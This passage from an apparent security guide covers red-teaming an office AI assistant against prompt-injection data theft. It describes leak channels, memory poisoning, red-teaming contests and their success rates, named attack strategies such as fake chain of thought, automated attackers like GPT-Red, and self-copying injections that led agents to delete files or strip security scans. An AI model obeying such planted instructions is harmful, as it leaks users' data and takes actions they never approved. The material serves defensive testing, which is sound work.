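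The controls are limits on recipients and an approval step that shows the employee the full message and all its recipients. The tester scripts a message to a team mailbox that stands in for an outside address, then tries an invitation and a forwarding rule. Another run should send a harmless link to a fictional colleague to find out whether internal messages get any scrutiny.

### Shared places and permissions

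An agent can leak data without sending it to anyone, by writing it somewhere outsiders can read. A coding agent might copy a password into a public code repository, and a support agent might paste internal notes into a ticket that the customer can see. Data loss prevention (DLP) software may ignore these edits because they happen in services the company has approved.

An agent can expose files by changing who can open them, without moving any data itself. CTech describes a demonstration in which Zenity used a malicious email to make Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, share a user's Google Drive with an attacker. The attacker could then download the files normally, without further help from the agent. In another demonstration, a poisoned calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet browser to expose local files and the user's password manager account.

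The company can give the agent read-only access where that is enough, and block outside sharing in the storage service. The receiving point for this path is a second test account with an outsider's permissions. After the script writes the canary or tries to change the sharing settings, the tester signs in to that account and looks for the canary.

### Third-party tools and connectors

When an agent calls an outside company's tool, that company receives whatever the model includes in the request. A translation service needs the contract it is translating, but not the email thread about it. Data loss prevention (DLP) software can't easily tell the two apart, because the organization running the agent approved the connection and expects documents to pass through it.

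A tool's maker may also be the attacker. Chu describes malicious servers that offer tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The agent can't tell such a server from a legitimate one, and instructions hidden in the tool descriptions make it hand over data. Approving each tool and limiting the fields it receives reduces the data that can leak this way. Reviewers have to approve a tool again whenever it changes, since its maker can alter it after the first review.

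The real model is more useful than a scripted one in this check, because the tester needs to know what the real model includes in its requests. The tester replaces the outside tool with a copy that records everything it receives, gives the assistant ordinary tasks, and searches the recordings for canaries from files that the tasks didn't require.

Other software on the user's computer can also use an agent to get data out. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack on Claude for Chrome that Manifold Security published in July 2026. A rogue extension in the same browser could fake a user's click to start one of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, the extension could also have Claude send emails from the user's account, which would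 give the data a way out.

In this attack, Claude for Chrome accepted a fake click as the user's own. The attack didn't depend on persuading the model, so it was not prompt injection in the usual sense, and training the model to ignore planted instructions would not have helped.

In May, Anthropic had restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks in response to an earlier flaw. Malwarebytes says the company acknowledged Manifold's two reports the next day and then closed both as resolved. ITbranschen, a Swedish IT news site, adds that Anthropic was already tracking the fake-click problem as part of a larger effort and classed the second finding, which attackers couldn't exploit on its own, as informative. The Hacker News (2026) examined the then-current version, found both weaknesses still present, and reported no patch as of 14 July.

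According to Malwarebytes' account of the research, the May fix changed what a caller could request without changing who could make requests. Testers should therefore check, in every permission mode, whether a harmless extension of their own can start a task. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity in Claude for Chrome's default mode, which showed an approval box before acting, and as critical in "Act without asking" mode, where the task ran silently.

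### Code that the agent runs

Many agents can write and run short programs, for example to add up a spreadsheet. A program with network access can send anything it can read, in any format, so it can encode a file more thoroughly than a model writing text could. With a hosted product, the traffic starts in the vendor's data centre, where the customer's DLP software can't inspect it.

The usual control is a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the program's connections. AIAIAI.FYI reports that one of the ReLeak attacks got data out through code even though the documentation said the sandbox blocked outbound traffic. The tester therefore checks a vendor's description of its sandbox by running a small program inside it. The program tries to send the canary to the team's server, first as a web request and then as a DNS lookup, since a block on one may not cover the other. It should also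 try to read a dummy file outside its own folder, because a sandbox that holds no private data has little to leak.

### Stored memory

When an attacker plants an instruction in the agent's memory, the private data leaves in a later session, by one of the other paths. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes work by the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a lasting "fact" and still treats it as true weeks later, in unrelated tasks.

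Storing the false entry may be the easy part. Chu cites an attack named MINJA that planted entries using only ordinary queries to the agent, with a 98.2% success rate. That figure measures how often the entry got into memory, not the rate of data theft.

DLP software can't connect the two sessions, and Chu warns that neither may look unusual by itself. The harness can limit this path by recording where each memory came from and refusing to store instructions from outside material. Chu's survey, which covers research up to April 2026, found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions, so a team has to write its own checks. The tester puts a harmless false fact, such as the wrong opening hours for a fictional supplier, in a test web page and has the assistant read it. The tester then removes the page and asks about the supplier in a new session. If the assistant gives the wrong hours, outside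 text can persist in its memory. The tester should then delete the entry and ask again to confirm that deletion works, because the team will need it if it discovers a real attack.

### The office assistant's paths

The table marks which of these paths the office assistant's design creates.

| Path | Present? | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Images and link previews | Yes, if the window displays them | Requests that arrive when an answer appears |
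| Web requests and searches | Yes | Page addresses and the record of queries |
| Domain-name lookups | Yes | The name server's log during a blocked web request |
| Outgoing messages | Yes | Outside recipients, invitations and forwarding rules |
| Shared places and permissions | Only if it can edit or share documents | What an outsider's account can open |
| Third-party tools | Yes, if another company supplies the web search | What the search supplier receives |
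| Code | Not by design | Whether the spreadsheet feature runs code |
| Stored memory | Only if it keeps notes between sessions | Whether a false fact survives into a new session |

The conditional answers should come from checking the harness's settings and running a test, since a vendor can add memory or code execution in an update. Requiring the employee to approve outgoing messages covers only one row of the table. An image, a web request or a lookup could still leak the contract number without an approval request, so those three checks should come first.

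## Testing with human red-teamers

A scripted path check can confirm that an egress control would stop the office assistant from sending out a stolen contract, but not whether the real model would try to send it after reading a planted email. Testing that requires a person to write emails that might fool the model and revise them when they fail.

### Choosing and briefing the testers

OpenAI has used outside testers since launching its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends listing the open questions about a system and then choosing people who can answer them. Ideally, testing in each area starts with a hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would cause it and who would be harmed.

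The source-by-sink table supplies these hypotheses for the office assistant. To test the cell in which a planted email gets the assistant to send out the test contract, the team needs a tester who has written successful injections. It also needs someone who does the employee's job and knows what a supplier's email normally looks like.

The briefing describes the product, its safeguards, the interface, the priorities and the format for reporting results. OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to find unknown risks, and sets the threat models in advance for more structured tests. A company with a week of testers' time could let them explore freely for the first two days and have them test the highest-scoring cells for the rest.

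Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recommend telling human attackers about every defence in the system. This follows the usual assumption in security that an attacker knows how the target works. The participants in their contest didn't know whether a defence was present, but they still found successful attacks against every defence.

### Deciding what testers can see

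Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing which version to test. Testing a model without safeguards reveals underlying weaknesses early, but the results may not apply to the finished product. Testing the released product gives the most accurate results, but by then its users are already exposed. For the office assistant, the team can test the same attacks with the injection classifier and egress controls off, then on. If an attack works only when these defenses are off, they help, and the company depends on them to stop it.

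Testers also need feedback. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence that shows untrusted text to the model as an image, participants chose a user task and an attack goal, edited a template, and inspected the response and the tool calls. Of 2,894 submissions, 386 worked against at least one model. An attacker emailing a real company wouldn't see the tool calls, but showing them to testers makes testing much faster, because a tester who knows that the assistant opened the contract but didn't send it can work on the second step. The team should record how much feedback testers had, since the success rate depends on it.

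Prizes also affect what testers look for. Nasr and colleagues scored each successful attack at 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, to encourage people to keep refining their attacks. A criminal has no reason to care about length, so a company copying this scheme might pay for shorter attacks it doesn't need. Paying for the first success in each cell of the table would spread testers' effort more widely.

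### Judging submissions and passing on findings

A program can judge most submissions by checking whether the canary arrived. It will sometimes be wrong, so Nasr and colleagues had human judges rule on appeals. Appeals only catch successful attacks that were scored as failures, because red-teamers don't appeal when a failed attack is scored as a success. The researchers therefore also manually checked the attacks scored as successes to make sure none had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

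OpenAI asks testers to record the exact input and output, the type of problem, its severity and the reasons for that rating. Ahmad and colleagues expected this format to need more detail as models gained tools. For the office assistant, a useful report would add the full trace, the versions of the model and harness, and how often the attack worked when the tester repeated it.

After testers report a behaviour, the company has to decide whether it breaks a rule. If the assistant puts a supplier's name in a web search, the testers may call it a leak while the product team considers it normal use. Once that is settled, the report can go to whoever can fix the problem. A missing recipient limit goes to the engineers who maintain the harness, while a company that buys its model would report a weakness in the model to the vendor. The company also turns the attack into a repeatable test. OpenAI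 did this with DALL-E 3, using GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the ones testers had written.

### In-house teams, outside experts, competitions and bounties

| Approach | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Early versions and confidential systems | Shares the developers' assumptions |
| Invited outside experts | Specialist knowledge and an independent view | Expensive, and slow to repeat |
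| Public competition | Many different attacks in a short time | Usually tests a simulation |
| Bug bounty on a live product | The whole system as users meet it | Finds flaws after release |

An in-house team should usually go first, because it can find the obvious problems before the company pays anyone else. Outside experts are less likely to share the developers' blind spots, but they need contracts and early access. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access can give these experts an unfair advantage in their own research or business. VentureBeat lists more than 400 external testers for OpenAI.

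Competitions attract far more variety, but their success rates depend partly on who takes part. In one challenge run by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without an injection classifier and 23.8% of the time with one. It is more likely that different people, or people with more practice, attempted the defended version than that the classifier helped the attackers.

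In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty that covers prompt injection and data exfiltration in its live products, including its browser and ChatGPT Agent. Its safety and security teams share the sorting of reports. Jailbreaks are out of scope. An injection must hijack the agent at least 50% of the time to qualify, which spares the company from investigating flukes. But the rule also excludes some serious attacks. An email attack that works 10% of the time is still serious because the attacker can send more emails. A company running its own bounty should set a lower threshold for attacks that are easy to repeat.

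Anthropic also uses the term "live bug bounty", but for a timed contest in simulated scenarios. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports on a one-week event run with Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming competitions. Expert red-teamers attacked several companies' models in 11 new scenarios across tool use, coding and computer use, without knowing which model they were testing. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario per model.

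Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.19%. The rate was 1.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the worst model in the contest reached 14.29%. Anthropic tested its models without the extra protections in its products, while the other companies' models ran in their normal configuration, which may have included safeguards, so this difference doesn't seem to favour Claude. The comparison does not measure the security of any finished Claude product, which would have more defences but also more places to attack.

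### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The most detailed public record of people attacking agents comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week Gray Swan contest with $40,000 in prizes. CAISI helped to analyse the contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

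Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tool calling, 15 involved coding, and 8 involved computer use, in which the agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through an ordinary conversation between a user and an agent. The participant wrote the text for one fixed spot in something the agent was about to read, such as an email, a file or a web page. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could call tools several times.

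The harmful action was always close to the agent's existing task. An equivalent for the office assistant would be attaching the wrong document to a reply the employee had asked for. This makes the test harder than one where the harmful action is obviously unrelated to the task.

Two judges assessed the attacks:

- The tool judge was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action.
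- The prompt judge was a language model that scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including whether it concealed the attack. The response had to score above 7 on every criterion.

Suppose the office assistant sends the contract to an outsider and then tells the employee. The tool judge would count this attack as a success, but the prompt judge would not. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read only the final answer, so an attack that leaves no sign there can go unnoticed even if the tool log records everything. They applied both judges in 32 scenarios, the tool judge alone in seven and the prompt judge alone in two, so not every scenario required concealment.

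Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. These rates exclude four pilot scenarios. Attacks succeeded most often in tool calling, at 4.8%, followed by computer use at 3.1% and coding at 2.5%. General ability was a poor predictor of resistance to attacks. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on it succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

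The concealment rule makes these rates much lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also satisfied the prompt judge. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions did, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A company worried about exfiltration should record the tool judge's result separately, because a contract has still leaked even if the assistant admits to sending it.

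Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. "Fake chain of thought" had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, and "emotional manipulation" had the lowest, at 1.6%. Most of the others fell between 3% and 4%, so blocking any one strategy would achieve little. They also found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest, named "holodeck", succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

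The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and four of the five families each came from a single person. This is a good reason for a company hiring testers to pay a few proven attackers instead of a large group of beginners.

### Transfer between models and the limits of the Arena

After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A red team should therefore start by collecting attacks that have beaten strong models.

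Only 44 attacks came from Opus 4.5, however, and the organisers ran each attack once per model. Many attacks failed when rerun, even on the model they had originally worked on. Participants could also adapt a successful attack on one model for another during the contest, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they otherwise would.

Publishing the attacks would be risky because they transfer between models. The organisers released 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed-source model. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and shared the full data with the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, which plans to use it to improve its tests.

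The overall success rates also have limits. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so effort was uneven. However, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the number of attackers was not clearly linked to the success rate. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, while a stranger emailing the office assistant would know neither. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off injection filters, which a real attacker would have to get past.

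The contest also made attacks harder by giving the attacker only one turn, so they couldn't build up to a request over several messages. In an independent test of GPT-5.2 described by VentureBeat, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over several turns. Jailbreaks are a different kind of attack, but the result suggests how much extra turns can matter.

Dziemian and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. The rates average experts and beginners together, so a skilled attacker could do better, and an attempt counted as a success only if the participant submitted it for judging. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in about a third of the scenarios. Successes also accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, so participants showed little sign of running out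 of attacks.

### The larger competition of 2025

An earlier Gray Swan contest drew more people but tested a broader mix of failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and caused every type of violation in every model. The contest ran for a month and offered $171,800 in prizes. It introduced new target behaviours each week, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and experts from the UK and US government institutes heard appeals.

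Participants could attack directly through the chat or indirectly through planted text. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. The gap is a good reason to test indirect injection separately.

These percentages are much higher than the Arena's because they are measured per session, and a session can contain many attempts. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in 2025, compared with 3.2% in the Arena. These two rates can't be used to measure how much agents improved between the contests, because the models and scenarios were different and the 2025 contest did not require concealment.

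### What people find and what they cannot cover

Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The people's advantage therefore came mostly from having many participants with different ideas. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks.

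Human testers can also notice failures that nobody had set out to find. Outside testers found that GPT-4o's voice feature sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI then built a test for it. A tester trying to steal the contract from the office assistant might notice that its automatic replies reveal where the employee is travelling. A program that only checks whether the contract reached an outside mailbox would record that run as a failed attack.

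But people can't repeat all their work every time the product changes. Testing each of the nine cells in the assistant's table 50 times with the safeguards on and 50 times with them off takes 900 attempts. At ten attempts an hour, that is 90 hours, and a new model, tool or set of instructions could make the results outdated. Even in *Render Before Reading*, which used a fixed set of tests, people covered 42 pairs of tasks and attack goals, while the automated attackers covered those and three more.

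A newer model can also be easier to attack than the one it replaces. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic contexts, including prompt injection, although Anthropic's product safeguards closed the gap in practice. A company that lacked such safeguards and upgraded its assistant without retesting could have unknowingly become less secure.

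## Testing with automated attackers and stored test suites

A company can't hire red-teamers every time its agent changes, but it can store the attacks they found in a regression suite. This is a set of tests that runs automatically after each change and catches known failures that have come back. To look for new failures, the company can use an automated attacker, usually another language model, which writes attacks, tries them on the agent and revises the ones that fail.

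OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, a model from mid-2026, show why a team needs both automated attackers and stored test suites. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed attacks that people had written for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. An automated attacker then wrote new attacks for a copy of the same contest. Some of these worked, exposing weaknesses that the stored attacks had missed, although the success rate per attempt was below 4%.

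### What to keep in the suite

Each test in the office assistant's suite needs an ordinary request from the employee, the planted text and its location, the attacker's goal, and a program that checks the result. If a human tester used a planted email to get the test contract out, the team saves that email, restores the fictional employee's mailbox to its earlier state, and has a program repeat the run.

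The suite also needs ordinary tasks with no injected instructions. If an update made the assistant ignore every instruction in every document, it would pass all the attack tests but could no longer follow the notes at the top of a form when filling it in.

Stored attacks become less useful once developers write fixes based on them. An engineer who can read the malicious email used in a test may add a filter that recognises its exact wording, and the test will then pass even though a reworded attack still succeeds. The team can reduce this problem by hiding some tests from the people who write the fixes.

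OpenAI did something similar. It ranked a set of automated attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back whole groups of tasks, including all those in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these held-back sets, and 89% in the best case, well short of its perfect score on the attacks from the Arena.

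### AgentDojo and the ageing of fixed benchmarks

AgentDojo is a shared test suite for indirect injection, published in 2024 by a group led by researchers at ETH Zurich. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes its four simulated settings: an office with email, a calendar and file storage; a bank; a travel-booking service; and a Slack workspace. The suite pairs user tasks with attacker tasks in more than 900 combinations. The planted text goes where an outsider's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, a program checks the state of the environment, for example whether money was transferred.

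AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as if it were the user's request. If the agent can't do the task even then, injection attacks will fail because it lacks the ability, so a low attack success rate is not evidence of security.

CAISI's new attacks, which worked far more often than known ones, ran in AgentDojo's simulated office. That difference between old and new attacks is also the main lesson from how the benchmark has aged. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper by Wallace and colleagues, reports that by July 2026 the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that leading models scored too close to perfect for the tests to tell them apart. The company's latest models also scored above 97% on several of its own tests for browsing and developer tools.

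AgentDojo's tasks are still difficult for models when the attacks are new. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attacker on 30 of the tasks, and it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12. Both models are from 2025, so the results don't show how the newest ones would do. They do suggest that the old attack texts stop being useful much sooner than the simulated offices and the checking programs.

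A high score on AgentDojo's original attacks is now a minimum requirement for a company's agent. A failure is still informative because it means an attacker could succeed with text that has been public for two years. The company will get more from copying AgentDojo's structure, with its own tools and invented contracts, than from running the benchmark unchanged.

### Open-source testing tools

Several free tools can run such tests, and they suit different jobs.

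garak, which the chipmaker NVIDIA maintains, works like a vulnerability scanner. It sends a model large sets of prompts, grouped by the weakness they probe, and uses detectors to count the replies that indicate a failure. A scan is a quick first look at a new model. Most of its tests examine what the model writes, however, so a good result leaves open what an agent would do with a mailbox.

Microsoft's AI red team developed PyRIT, a toolkit for people who write their own tests. It includes connections to the system under test, converters that translate or rephrase prompts, scorers that evaluate the results, and a database that records every exchange. A tester can have one model converse with the target and adjust its approach after each reply. PyRIT is more flexible than a scanner but requires more programming.

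promptfoo is the closest of these tools to a regression suite. Developers list test cases and expected results in a configuration file, and the tool runs them against the application. A company can have it run automatically before each release and stop the release if a test fails. It can also generate attacks from a description of the application.

The office assistant's team would still have to connect any of these tools to its isolated test account and write the program that searches the outside mailbox for the contract. It should also make sure that the attacking model can write effective injections and doesn't refuse to. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger models wrote more effective injections and that models with safety training sometimes refused to write them. If no attacks succeed, it may only be because the attacker was too weak or refused. The team can check by running the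 attacker against a deliberately vulnerable version of the assistant, where it should succeed.

### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for the Atlas browser's agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful behavior more likely.

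The attacker tests drafts of a planted text before submitting a final version. It sends each draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the text and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the trace to work out why the draft failed, then revises and retests it, several times if necessary. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders. The company intends this advantage because it wants to find each flaw first.

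In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI reports that other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. The post is good evidence that the method finds serious flaws, but it gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how many flaws the method misses.

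Each discovery starts what OpenAI calls a rapid response loop:

1. The attacker finds a new class of attack that works.
2. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent's model against it, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed.
3. Engineers use the traces to improve the defences around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in its context.
4. OpenAI releases the update and continues the search against the new version.

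OpenAI can also feed in techniques it sees real attackers using. This loop produced the update OpenAI described in December 2025, and the retrained model went to all Atlas users.

A company that buys its model can't retrain it, but it can still act on the attacks that testing finds. If an automated attacker got its office assistant to email a contract to an outsider, the company could tighten the limit on recipients the same day, report the model's weakness to the vendor, and add the attack to the regression suite.

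### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach from one browser to many kinds of agent. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models learn by competing with each other. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning for a production model. One round works as follows:

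1. The training software chooses a task, a defending model and a malicious goal, such as sending out a secret key.
2. It picks a place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. GPT-Red may change only that place.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and a rejected attack earns no reward.
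5. The defender meets the final version partway through its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. The software updates both models according to their rewards.

Because the defender has to finish the user's task, it can't win by refusing to do anything.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Adding defenders with different weaknesses forced it to probe each one. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine models, then tried the attacks that had beaten each model on the other eight, where they did not always work. A regression suite built against one model may therefore miss the weaknesses of its replacement, so a team that changes models needs to search for new attacks as well as rerun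 the old tests.

The attackers also exploited mistakes in the scoring. One training task banned emoji and symbols, and an attacker's prompt requested the answer in Chinese. The checking program wrongly counted the Chinese text as a violation. Anyone who uses an automated attacker should read a sample of its successes before reporting a success rate.

### What GPT-Red could break

In OpenAI's copy of the Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so memorised attacks can't explain the result.

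The real gap between GPT-Red and people is probably smaller than the gap between these figures. Wallace and colleagues say they compared average success rates. In each scenario, they replaced the human-written attack with one written by a model. The 13% therefore seems to be how often individual human attacks worked, not the share of scenarios that participants could break as a group. In the original contest, participants together had beaten even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in about a third of the scenarios.

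GPT-Red could also test draft attacks on the target before submitting one. GPT-5.5, a production model without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and its success rate rose substantially once it could test drafts. Testing on the target explains part of GPT-Red's advantage, and a company can let any capable model do the same.

In a test on a real system, GPT-Red attacked an agent built by Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers in Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the system allowed; ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for $0.50; and cancelling another customer's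 order.

The published attack used false information to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Ordinary software can check who sent a Slack message, so the designers of a similar agent could close this gap without relying on the model's judgement. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were in testing when it published its results. The test covered only one agent, but it shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real system.

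The experiment closest to data theft from an office assistant used ten exfiltration tasks against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three runs through the tasks, choosing which to attack next and carrying over what they had learned. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Ten tasks and one small target model are a narrow basis for a general claim about data theft, but the result suggests that an ordinary model would find a company's easiest leaks and could miss harder ones.

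### The fake chain-of-thought attack

An early version of GPT-Red found an effective class of attack called "fake chain-of-thought". The planted text imitates the private reasoning a model produces before it answers, and the model treats it as its own. Ye and colleagues discovered the attack independently, and it fits the role confusion they described. The attack was also the most successful strategy in the Arena. A company should assume that real attackers can find it too.

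OpenAI reports that direct injections of this type succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had used GPT-Red's attacks to train the newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections.

These numbers are a real improvement, but the model was tested against the same attacker that helped train it. The held-back sets are a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar attacks, and some attacks in those sets still succeeded more than 10% of the time. The direct-injection figures don't measure how often an email could make an office assistant leak a contract, because in a direct injection the attacker writes to the model as its user.

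### What a simulator leaves out

A simulated environment contains only the tools and routes its builders put there. If the simulated office records a leak only when the assistant calls the send-message tool, an automated attacker won't find leaks through images or domain-name lookups. SalesBleed, which used domain-name lookups to get data out of Salesforce's agents, would not have appeared in that simulator however long the search ran. The path checks with a scripted model are therefore still necessary.

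OpenAI's tests overstate the risk from real attackers in some ways and understate it in others. GPT-Red sometimes had access to the target's full trace, which an outsider would not. Its copy of the Arena also lacked the system-level safeguards of a finished product, so its success rates there are higher than a real attacker's would be. But GPT-Red had less training with images and with attacks spread over several turns, and it could plant text in only one tool response or a small set of files. An outsider who emails the office assistant and also edits a shared document might find a combination that GPT-Red never tried.

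Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios and kinds of attack that it misses. A person also has to choose its goals, and it searches only for attacks that achieve them.

### Injections that copy themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a type of attack that a test suite built only around stolen contracts would miss. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes planted text that gets an agent to carry out a malicious task and copy that same text into its own output, such as an email or file. If another agent reads that output, the attack could spread like a computer worm.

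OpenAI found these attacks in June, while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. In one simulation, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, an agent removed a security scan from a software build script. The email and file attacks worked on research models derived from GPT-5.4 mini, while a longer attack through a series of Slack messages worked on GPT-5.5.

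Cross notes that the published examples show a single agent copying the text, not a chain of agents passing it on, and that OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations. According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a report on the Chinese IT news site CBINEWS, OpenAI had added copying to the attacker's goals, so the models did not come up with the idea unprompted. The company now includes copying in GPT-Red's training so that future models will learn to resist it.

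Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) had already demonstrated the type of attack that OpenAI presented as new. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, they built a worm that extracted confidential data from a network of AI email assistants. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware also found a set of flaws in ChatGPT, including one that allowed worm-like spread, and that OpenAI patched them in December 2025. OpenAI's contribution was to show that an automated search could produce such attacks against much more recent models.

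The office assistant's team can test for copying by putting a harmless made-up phrase in a planted email. After the run, a program searches outgoing messages, shared documents and stored notes for the phrase. Mail software often quotes the original message in a reply, so the tester should switch quoting off to see whether the assistant itself copied the phrase. A second run with quoting on is also worth doing, because the planted text will then reach the recipient even if the first assistant ignored it. The team can have a second test assistant read that reply to see how it responds.

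### Cheaper attackers from academic research

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, and few companies could afford to train their own version. Academic researchers have been working on attackers that need much less computing power.

PIMiner, a system built by Wang and colleagues, keeps written notes instead of retraining a model. After each set of tests, it records which strategies worked, on which models and tasks, and when they failed. For a new target, it selects the most relevant notes and makes a small number of attempts, such as ten. On 21 Arena scenarios that it had not practised on, PIMiner successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16, GPT-5.1 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 9. It received only the agent's final output and whether the attack had worked, so its access was closer to an outside attacker's than GPT-Red's was. With only 21 scenarios, one extra success moves the rate by almost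 five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Another way to save effort is to learn more from each failed attack. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, score an attack by how far it moves the agent towards the malicious goal, even if the agent never gets there. For the office assistant, an email that makes it open the contract but not send it is a much better starting point for the next attack than an email it ignores. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their attacker succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best existing automatic method they tested.

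Hofer and colleagues compared two established attack methods across 80 pairs of tasks. One uses a model's internal numbers to build gibberish strings, and succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The other has a language model write and revise readable text, and succeeded 45.2% of the time against the same model. The readable attacks worked only about 5% of the time against GPT-5, even though the attacker could practise on GPT-5.

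Attacks the researchers developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, which matches the pattern in the Arena. A team that tests a cheap substitute will probably collect attacks that fail on the real assistant, and may wrongly conclude that the assistant is secure.

### When to rerun the tests

The schedule below is a reasonable default for the office assistant. It uses the regression suite to test for known attacks and the automated attacker to look for new weaknesses that a change might have introduced.

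| Change | Stored tests to rerun | New search |
|---|---|---|
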